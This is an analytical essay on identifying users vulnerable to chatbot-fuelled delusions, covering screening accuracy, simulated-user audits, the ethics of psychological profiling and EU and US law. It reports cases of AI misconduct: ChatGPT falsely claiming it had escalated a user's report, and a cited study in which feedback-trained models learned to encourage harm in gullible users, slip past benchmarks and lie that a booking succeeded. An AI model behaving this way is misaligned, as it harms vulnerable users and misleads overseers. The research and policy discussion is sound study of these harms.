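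OpenAI has also begun to connect warning signs across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's own difficult multi-conversation tests, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Their factual accuracy averaged 4.34 out of 5. The summaries don't yet cover delusions, which typically build up over many conversations.

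Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and shows a banner with helplines when it finds them. For delusions, Anthropic's post *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes changes to how Claude responds, but no separate detector. The post reports how often Claude replies appropriately but not how often the classifier is right.

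Users can't rely on a chatbot's own account of what it has detected. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review and that his distress had triggered a moderation flag. Adler found that these claims were false.

### Questions from clinicians

Screening works better where the problem is more common. Suppose that 5% of the patients at a psychiatric clinic have delusions that a chatbot is making worse. The test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would then have a positive predictive value of 17%, over 40 times the value for a million ordinary users. A false alarm would also do less harm, because it would lead to another question in an appointment already scheduled.

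Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask about chatbot use when someone has new psychosis, unstable moods or a change in behaviour. They suggest asking what the person uses the chatbot for, how human it seems to them, how much they trust its answers, and whether they use it most when they are sleepless, intoxicated or under acute stress. Clinicians could also read parts of the chats with the patient. Nobody seems to have tested how accurately such questions identify people whose beliefs a chatbot is changing.

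Patients may tell a chatbot things that they don't tell a therapist. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of Sophie Rottenberg, aged 29, who had told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case involved depression, not delusions, but a patient could hide a delusion in the same way, particularly if they think of the chatbot as an ally. Clinicians also see only people who seek help or whose families bring them in, and by then the belief may be fixed.

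### Safeguards that need no profile

Companies can make a chatbot safer for all its users without working out who is vulnerable. Costello and colleagues' accuracy instruction, which cut the rise in conspiracy belief by about two-thirds, worked this way. Suppose a safeguard for all users halves the risk. It prevents 500 of the 1,000 cases. If a company applies an equally effective safeguard only to people flagged by the test with 80% sensitivity, it prevents 400. With a trait whose standardised difference is 0.8, it prevents about 240. In general, a targeted safeguard prevents more harm only if:

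effect of targeted safeguard > effect of universal safeguard / sensitivity

At 48% sensitivity, the targeted version has to be more than twice as effective as a version given to everyone to do as much good. A phone call from a trained person might be that effective, and no company could offer one to everybody. A chatbot that stops agreeing with delusions seems unlikely to need targeting, since other users would presumably benefit from it too.

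Some safeguards respond to how people use a chatbot rather than to their personal traits. ChatGPT, for example, now suggests breaks during long sessions. Safety researchers proposed this after a study with MIT in early 2025, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and the idea lapsed for months, according to MIT Media Lab's copy of *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which Khaleej Times also carried. No published results show whether the reminders affect anyone's beliefs.

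#### Tests with simulated users

A safeguard for everyone still has to work for vulnerable people, and researchers can test this by simulating such people instead of finding them. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had a language model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user had a different goal, such as getting agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. The simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

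Concerning replies were most common, and increased fastest from turn to turn, when the simulated user had psychosis or mania. Simulated healthy users who wanted the same things got significantly safer replies. A chatbot that looks safe in tests with typical users may therefore be unsafe for someone who is becoming psychotic. But the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the scores don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

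The automated scores correlated at 0.49 with clinicians' ratings of single replies, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Claude models had played both the user and the judge, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that favouritism can't explain Sonnet's lead, but they describe repeating the test only for Sonnet, so it isn't clear how far ahead it would be if GPT-5 had judged all nine models.

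#### Tests with real conversations

Ten turns is a short conversation compared with those in reported cases. For *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply in each. GPT-5.4's replies were delusional (for example, endorsing a delusion) 15.6% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the original replies. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%, so GPT-5.4's rate is still a large improvement.

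Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user from 30.0% to 41.1%. Anthropic found a similar weakness by having Claude models continue older conversations, some of which had become sycophantic. Sonnet 4.5 corrected course in 16.5% of these conversations and Opus 4.5 in 10%, although Sonnet 4.5 had scored almost perfectly in the short simulated ones. Not all of the older conversations needed correcting, because Anthropic hadn't selected them for bad replies. Even so, a good score over ten turns seems to be weak evidence of how a model will behave after three weeks.

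Chatbots may also treat vulnerable users differently even if no one designed them to. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided users into two groups by their scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. GPT-4.1 asked the higher-risk group fewer follow-up questions. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and the difference may have arisen because the groups talked about different things. If the result holds up, companies would have a good reason to collect trait questionnaires from volunteers, to test the chatbot rather than to sort its users.

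### When a trait would add to behavioural signs

Suppose a pattern of behaviour, such as nightly sessions with escalating claims, appears in half of the people who will come to harm and in 1% of everyone else. These invented figures illustrate how a trait with a standardised difference of 0.8 could help identify people at risk.

| What the company flags | Cases found, out of 1,000 | False alarms | True cases among those flagged |
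|---|---|---|---|
| High trait score | 480 | 199,800 | 0.2% |
| Behaviour | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| Behaviour and high trait score | 240 | 1,998 | 10.7% |

Adding the trait more than doubles the positive predictive value but misses half of the cases that behaviour alone would have found. It would be a poor choice for triggering a response that takes little effort, such as a gentler reply or a reminder to sleep, but it could be worthwhile for deciding which conversations a small team of reviewers should read first.

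The last row also assumes that the trait is as informative among people who already show the behaviour as it is among everyone else. Whether it is depends on how the trait has its effect. If schizotypy leads to delusions only by drawing people into long mystical conversations, a company that can see those conversations gains nothing from knowing the trait. But the trait would still help to separate people in danger from people enjoying a story if the same conversation changes beliefs more in people high in schizotypy. So a trait adds most when it reflects susceptibility, which researchers have hardly measured for schizotypy, absorption or loneliness.

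A trait could also be useful before there is any behaviour to observe, or if it helped predict which response would work. Delusion-prone people in CIP's survey more often felt patronised by an AI's support, so a standard message of concern might put off some of the users it is meant for. Researchers could measure traits in volunteers who agree to share their chats, predict later belief change from behaviour alone, and then check whether adding the trait improves predictions for people whose data wasn't used to build the model.

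## Whether it is right to profile users for vulnerability

Profiling means inferring someone's traits or risks from their answers, messages or behaviour in order to treat them differently. Even a company with a good test for vulnerability would have to decide whether to use it on people who came for help with an essay or a recipe. On current evidence, profiling users for a trait like schizotypy is hard to justify without their consent. Responding to what a person is visibly doing in a conversation is easier to justify, although it can also go wrong.

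### The argument for profiling

1. Companies owe care to users whom their chatbots may harm.
2. Some users face more risk than others.
3. Companies can detect who those users are.
4. Acting on this information does more good than harm.
5. Therefore, companies should profile users for vulnerability.

A pharmacist who asks about allergies before handing over penicillin relies on much the same reasoning, and few customers find the question intrusive.

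The first premise gives companies a reason to act on vulnerability they notice, but a much weaker reason to look for it. Similarly, bartenders should stop serving a customer who is obviously drunk, but they have no duty to find out which customers have alcoholic parents. One objection to the premise is that a chatbot is more like a library. Libraries lend books on the occult to anybody, and we don't expect librarians to work out which borrowers might take them too seriously. But every borrower gets the same book, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one person, and the company that trained it can find out how those replies turn out.

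Profiling users for vulnerability also raises a privacy problem. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Most didn't believe the chatbot could care about them or share their feelings, but its detailed understanding and helpfulness still led them to tell it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have. They wanted more control over when a chatbot expresses empathy, and safer handling of their data. When people confide in a chatbot because it is helpful, they aren't agreeing to a psychological assessment.

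Companies already scan conversations for suicidal messages, and defenders of profiling can cite this as a precedent. A schizotypy score goes further than detecting what a user wrote, because it is a conclusion about the user that they never stated and may not know. The company could also keep the score long after the conversation ends.

The second premise is probably true, but researchers have mostly shown that groups differ in their beliefs and their use of chatbots, not that the same conversation harms some people more. Even a correct group average can lead to unfair treatment. Suppose 5% of users belong to churches whose members expect to hear God, and they are no more likely than other users to be harmed. Questionnaires on schizotypy and absorption ask about sensing invisible presences, so a test built on these traits might wrongly flag 60% of these churchgoers and 20% of other users.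 The churchgoers would then account for 14% of the false alarms despite being 5% of users.

The company could use a higher cut-off for religious users, but then it would have to record who is religious. A better reply is that doctors also treat groups differently, for example by offering some cancer tests only to people over a certain age. Patients can refuse those tests, and a false alarm usually leads to a second test. Whether unequal treatment wrongs chatbot users depends on what happens to the people a company flags.

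The same is true of errors in detection, which undermine the third premise because most alarms would be false. If a share p of flagged people are really heading for harm, flagging does more good than harm only when:

benefit to each true case / cost to each false alarm > (1 − p) / p

When p is 0.4%, as in the earlier example of a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, the benefit has to be at least 249 times the harm. When p is 4.8%, as in the example of behavioural warning signs, the benefit has to be about 20 times the harm. Making a chatbot slightly less effusive does almost no harm to a wrongly flagged user, so either test might justify it. Having a stranger read someone's private messages does more harm, and telling people that they may be developing psychosis could do a great deal.

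### The stigma of a psychosis-risk label

Psychiatrists have debated this harm for years, because specialist clinics tell young people with mild or early symptoms that they are at "clinical high risk" of psychosis. A 2021 meta-analysis by Gonzalo Salazar de Pablo and colleagues found that about a quarter of such patients develop psychosis within three years, so most carry the label without developing the illness in that time. In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association listed a similar condition, attenuated psychosis syndrome, in the DSM-5 only as a subject for further study. Critics had warned that a formal diagnosis would stigmatise young people and expose them to drugs they didn't need.

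In a small 2015 study, Lawrence Yang and colleagues found that young patients felt more shame about their symptoms than about being identified as at risk. The evidence from these clinics therefore doesn't show that the label causes most of the harm. People who already hear faint voices may feel ashamed whether or not a clinician has a name for the experience, and some find a name reassuring.

Stigma may still matter a lot to those who feel it. Nicolas Rüsch and colleagues followed young people at risk of psychosis in Zurich and reported, also in 2015, that those who felt more harmed by stigma were more likely to have developed schizophrenia a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for symptoms. But few participants developed schizophrenia, and early signs of illness could have made some participants more sensitive to how others saw them, so the study doesn't establish that stigma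 contributed to the illness.

A chatbot company would be in a worse position than a clinic to tell people they are at risk. People at a clinic have usually sought help, or their families have, and a clinician can explain what the risk means and offer treatment. A chatbot user may have no symptoms, and so nothing to feel ashamed of until a message suggests that something is wrong. If only one flagged user in 250 is heading for harm, compared with one patient in four, the label is also far more likely to be false.

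A company could spare users the shame of being labelled by keeping the flag secret, but then they couldn't correct it, and it could still reach others through a data breach, a court order or a curious employee. So the company must either tell people something distressing that is probably untrue or secretly keep a psychiatric judgement about them. It can avoid both problems if the chatbot responds to a worrying conversation without leaving a lasting record about the user.

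### Paternalism about unusual beliefs

People are entitled to believe strange things. The 800 people in Dagnall and colleagues' survey who combined strong paranormal beliefs with many unusual experiences had normal well-being, and it seems hard to justify a technology company protecting them from their own opinions.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and wants to take the risk, the bystander may only warn him. Philosophers now call the first kind of interference soft paternalism, which means stopping people from doing what they wouldn't choose if they were informed and thinking clearly. Hard paternalism means overruling a choice they have made freely.

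Soft paternalism could justify stepping in when a user is losing the ability to make decisions, but not because of what the user believes. The difficult cases lie in between, such as William, the father in Treasure's paper who quit his job to follow a sign in an advert. Most people would consider his decision terrible. If he had told a chatbot his plan, it could have asked how he would pay his rent. Alerting someone else would be much harder to defend, unless there was other evidence that he was ill.

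The objection also has less force than it first seems, because a chatbot doesn't interfere with people by declining to agree with them. A user who says they are a prophet is still free to believe it after the chatbot replies that it sees no evidence. Users can reasonably object if the chatbot disagrees with them because of a hidden psychological score while flattering everyone else, but they would have little reason to complain if it were equally honest with all its users.

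### Three users

A devout woman who talks with God every morning, and sometimes hears an answer, might ask a chatbot about scripture and mention what God told her. Like the congregants Luhrmann studied, she probably scores high on absorption, and a questionnaire might also count her experiences as signs of schizotypy. A company that profiled users by these traits would flag her as vulnerable, although nothing she is doing suggests danger. Psychiatrists have long been wary of this mistake, and the standard definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that other members of a person's culture or religion ordinarily accept.

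The chatbot should answer her question about scripture. If she later writes that God has told her to stop taking insulin, it should respond to the plan to stop. It would have the same reason to do so if she had got the idea from a diet website, so it doesn't need a view on whether God speaks to people.

A novelist presents the opposite problem, because his behaviour looks alarming even though his traits are irrelevant. For three months he has spent every night until 4 a.m. writing the part of a messiah, while the chatbot plays the disciples. A detector for long sessions, lost sleep and cosmic claims could reasonably flag him. But the mistake need not disrupt him much, because the chatbot could step out of the story and ask whether he is still writing fiction, and he could say yes and carry on.

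A question like this protects a user less if they no longer see the story as fiction but know which answer will keep it going. In that case, the company could look for signs outside the story, such as the user giving away possessions because the disciples told them to. A high absorption score would add little evidence, since many novelists presumably have one.

The third user is becoming manic. A month ago he was an accountant with low scores on every trait in this literature. Now he sleeps three hours a night, sends hundreds of messages a day about a company he believes will end poverty, and plans to put his savings into it on Friday. A personality test at sign-up would have missed him, but his recent behaviour is much more informative. Mill's exception plausibly applies, since mania impairs judgement and in a month he may be horrified by the decision.

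Even here, the chatbot can start with modest steps. It can stop praising the plan, point out how little he has slept, and suggest that he wait a week and show the figures to someone he trusts. Contacting another person without his permission would be much more serious, because the company could be wrong about him, and that person might be an abusive partner.

A trait profile flags the devout woman for no good reason, doesn't show whether the novelist is in trouble, and fails to flag the accountant.

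Three invented cases aren't enough to establish how often a profile would help, though. Some delusion-prone users might benefit from a warning before their behaviour changes, but nobody has yet shown that a company could identify them or that the warning would work.

### Using a profile against people

A score that identifies who needs protection also identifies who is easiest to exploit, and exploitation requires much less accuracy. Suppose one in 1,000 users is vulnerable, compared with one in 250 of the users a test flags. The test is too weak to justify telling anyone that they are at risk. But a fraudster who messaged only the flagged users would get four times as many victims per message, and the 249 failed messages for each victim would cost almost nothing to send.

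A chatbot can also learn to target susceptible people without anyone building a profile. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by, for example, drugs, theft or violence. Some users, called "gameable", rewarded the model for encouraging what they wanted to do, while the rest rewarded good advice. Background text about each gameable user hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

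Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It made this distinction even between two users whose stories were almost identical apart from their character traits. It also targeted gameable users when the background text didn't describe them as gullible, so it didn't depend on that cue.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on them as the original. Reading random conversations might not reveal it either. If a model encouraged harm in 80% of its conversations with gameable users, those harmful conversations would make up 1.6% of the total, and an auditor who read 100 conversations at random would find none of them about one time in five.

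Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For instance, in a task where a booking tool failed, the unfiltered model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, while the filtered one learned to talk users out of booking.

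The users in these experiments were simulated, the researchers planted the cues for the model to find, and the model is tiny by current standards. The results therefore don't show that any commercial chatbot targets vulnerable people. But they are good evidence that banning vulnerability profiles wouldn't be enough to prevent such targeting, because ordinary training on users' approval can also produce it.

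### Messages matched to personality

Most research on exploiting personality is about a different technique, rewording a message to suit the recipient. A phone advert might promise adventure to people who are high in openness, and reliability to people who are low in it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports three studies, each with between 432 and 669 participants, in which people found political adverts more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. A popup warning them about the targeting made no meaningful difference to this effect.

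Other experiments had mixed results. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write messages about flu vaccines and smartwatches for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Among 189 Chinese participants, matching worked in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for them by about 0.7 standard deviations. On average, participants preferred the down-to-earth vaccine message, written for people low in openness, to the artistic one, written for people high in openness, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. Their own openness made no significant difference.

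When Xu and colleagues required each version to describe the same core features, matching worked across several traits and topics. So GPT-4 may have weakened its messages in the first study by changing their substance along with their style. But people in that study chose the more persuasive of two messages shown side by side, which doesn't measure how much either message would have changed their beliefs.

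A real campaign also has to guess people's personalities. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, reviewed 41 studies and found that digital traces such as social media activity predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, equivalent to a correlation of 0.22. If matching a message to someone's true personality added two points of persuasion, matching it to a guess this poor would add less than half a point. Perla and colleagues conclude that the combined effect of guessing and matching approaches zero once they account for flaws in the studies.

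Results from live advertising are also discouraging for would-be manipulators. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran AI-written adverts on Meta's platforms, tailored to women, men, younger adults or older adults. The tailored adverts didn't get significantly more engagement than a general one, and some got less. This wasn't a randomised experiment, because Meta's system chose which people within each group saw each advert, and the adverts were tailored to age and gender, not personality. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little benefit from any method of tailoring a chatbot's arguments to people's attitudes and demographics.

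Personalisation may affect what people tell a chatbot more than what they believe. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a written profile of the user that included psychological traits, and a third had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended mainly on repeated use, not on personalisation. However, personalisation did affect their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.

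Knowing someone's current state might be more useful to a manipulator than knowing their personality. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it had these signals and 26% when it didn't. But the chatbot with the signals was also instructed to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, and it asked fewer questions. The instructions could have made it more persuasive even if the signals were useless, and with 24 participants the size of the effect is very uncertain.

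There is little reason to fear that a chatbot could use a Big Five profile to talk people into anything. Failed attempts to match messages to personalities are much less reassuring when a company or fraudster uses a profile to choose whom to approach, or approaches people while they are sleepless or grieving.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health or religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The prohibition can also cover data from which such facts can be inferred. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation is covered. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the customer may be buying for somebody else.

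A company that estimated its users' risk of psychosis would therefore almost certainly be processing health data. A score for extraversion probably wouldn't count as health data. Schizotypy is also a personality trait, but a company that measured it to predict psychosis would have trouble arguing that the score wasn't health data. The exception that allows processing such data to protect someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it wouldn't cover most users in distress. When Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk in 2017, it left out the EU, where privacy law made such scanning difficult.

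The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Suspending an account might have such an effect, but giving a gentler reply almost certainly wouldn't.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a draft that also covered people's "known or predicted personality traits". Legislators dropped those words from the final text, so the ban doesn't cover personality as such.

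*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) excludes loneliness from Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can be lonely, whereas a "specific" situation means something like a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. The other rows of this table apply the Commission's definitions to conditions it doesn't discuss.

| Vulnerability | Does Article 5(1)(b) cover it? |
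|---|---|
| Loneliness | No, according to the Commission |
| High schizotypy | Probably not, because many people with it have no impairment |
| Schizophrenia or bipolar disorder | Probably, if it is a long-term impairment that limits participation in society |
| A sleepless week or a recent bereavement | Probably not, because neither is a disability or an economic situation |

The guidelines don't bind courts, which could read the Act more broadly. Galli and Novelli argue that vulnerability is part of every interaction between people and AI, to a degree that depends on the design, and that "specific social situation" could cover it. That reading would fit the evidence that the same person is more vulnerable with one chatbot than with another, but the word "specific" would then exclude very little.

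People outside the listed groups have some protection under Article 5(1)(a), which bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions and cause significant harm. The European Commission states that this ban can cover exploiting loneliness and using personal data to write messages that exploit an individual's weaknesses. It can also cover a system that learned to manipulate people through training on human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. Williams and colleagues demonstrated something close to this. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page confirms that the company need not have intended harm.

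Both bans concern behaviour, so changing someone's beliefs isn't enough. One of them might apply if a chatbot convinced a lonely man that it loved him and he gave up his flat to spend the money on the chatbot. If he did nothing differently, neither would clearly apply. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act doesn't prevent companies from using information about vulnerability to help people. The Commission gives the example of a bank, which may consider a client's age or economic situation to protect vulnerable clients if it complies with other laws. For a chatbot company, the main legal obstacle to protective profiling is therefore the GDPR.

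### American state laws

The first American laws on companion chatbots require companies to respond to what users write, but don't require them to assess personality. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements on suicide and adds protections for children, such as reminders to take a break. From July 2027, operators there must report how often they refer users to crisis services, without including personal information. Neither law has a comparable requirement for delusions.

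Other state laws limit what companies can do with the information. In 2025, Utah restricted when mental health chatbots can sell or share users' health information, or use what people write to target adverts at them. Washington's 2023 My Health My Data Act also covers health information that a company uses an algorithm to infer from data that aren't about health. Companies need consent to collect such data unless they need it to provide something the customer has asked for, so a secret psychosis-risk score would be difficult to defend under that law too.

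### Middle courses

The simplest way to respect privacy is to offer users a voluntary check, much as ChatGPT already lets adults nominate a trusted contact. But people at risk may not take part. Those who distrust technology companies, or who feel better than ever because they are becoming manic, are unlikely to volunteer. If a test has a sensitivity of 80% but only 30% of people heading for harm agree to take it, the company will find 24% of them.

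Asking people while they are well avoids part of this problem. Some people with bipolar disorder write directives about how clinicians should treat them if they become ill and refuse help. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported the idea, and most supporters mentioned how distorted their thinking becomes during an episode. A chatbot could let users leave similar instructions, such as to stop discussing business ideas with them after three nights of little sleep. But the survey respondents were considering directives for doctors, and might not trust a company in the same way.

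Another possibility is to keep the profile on the user's own phone or computer, where the company can't read it, sell it or lose it in a data breach. But the most capable chatbots run on company servers, so the device has to send some instruction to influence the reply. A company that received the instruction "do not endorse supernatural claims" could guess why the user needed it. The instruction would reveal less if many people chose the same setting for other reasons, such as a dislike of flattery. A relative could also read a profile kept on a shared phone, and may be the person the user most wants to keep it from.

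Responding to what users say and do avoids most of these problems and should be the default. A chatbot can respond when a user describes a plan, mentions a week without sleep or grows more convinced of a belief, without judging what sort of person the user is. It still has to process sensitive messages, and it will sometimes mistake a novelist's fiction for the novelist's own beliefs or plans. Companies can limit the harm by starting with responses that barely inconvenience users, and by letting them see and correct anything the chatbot remembers about their state of mind.

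Telling users about the profiling wouldn't be enough on its own. Wei and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it could read their heart rate, but found no clear sign that their opinions moved any less. They recommend letting users inspect how a system adapts to them and offering a mode that actually turns the sensing off. The same safeguards could apply to inferences about loneliness or delusion-proneness.

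If a company does keep information about users' vulnerability, it should use it only for safety. It should keep the information away from advertising and sales, delete it after a fixed time, and never train a chatbot to win approval from users it has flagged as vulnerable. Outsiders would find it hard to check this by reading the company's policies, but they could borrow a method from Williams and colleagues. They would open pairs of accounts that are identical except that one user seems dependent on the chatbot, ask for the same advice from each account, and compare the replies.
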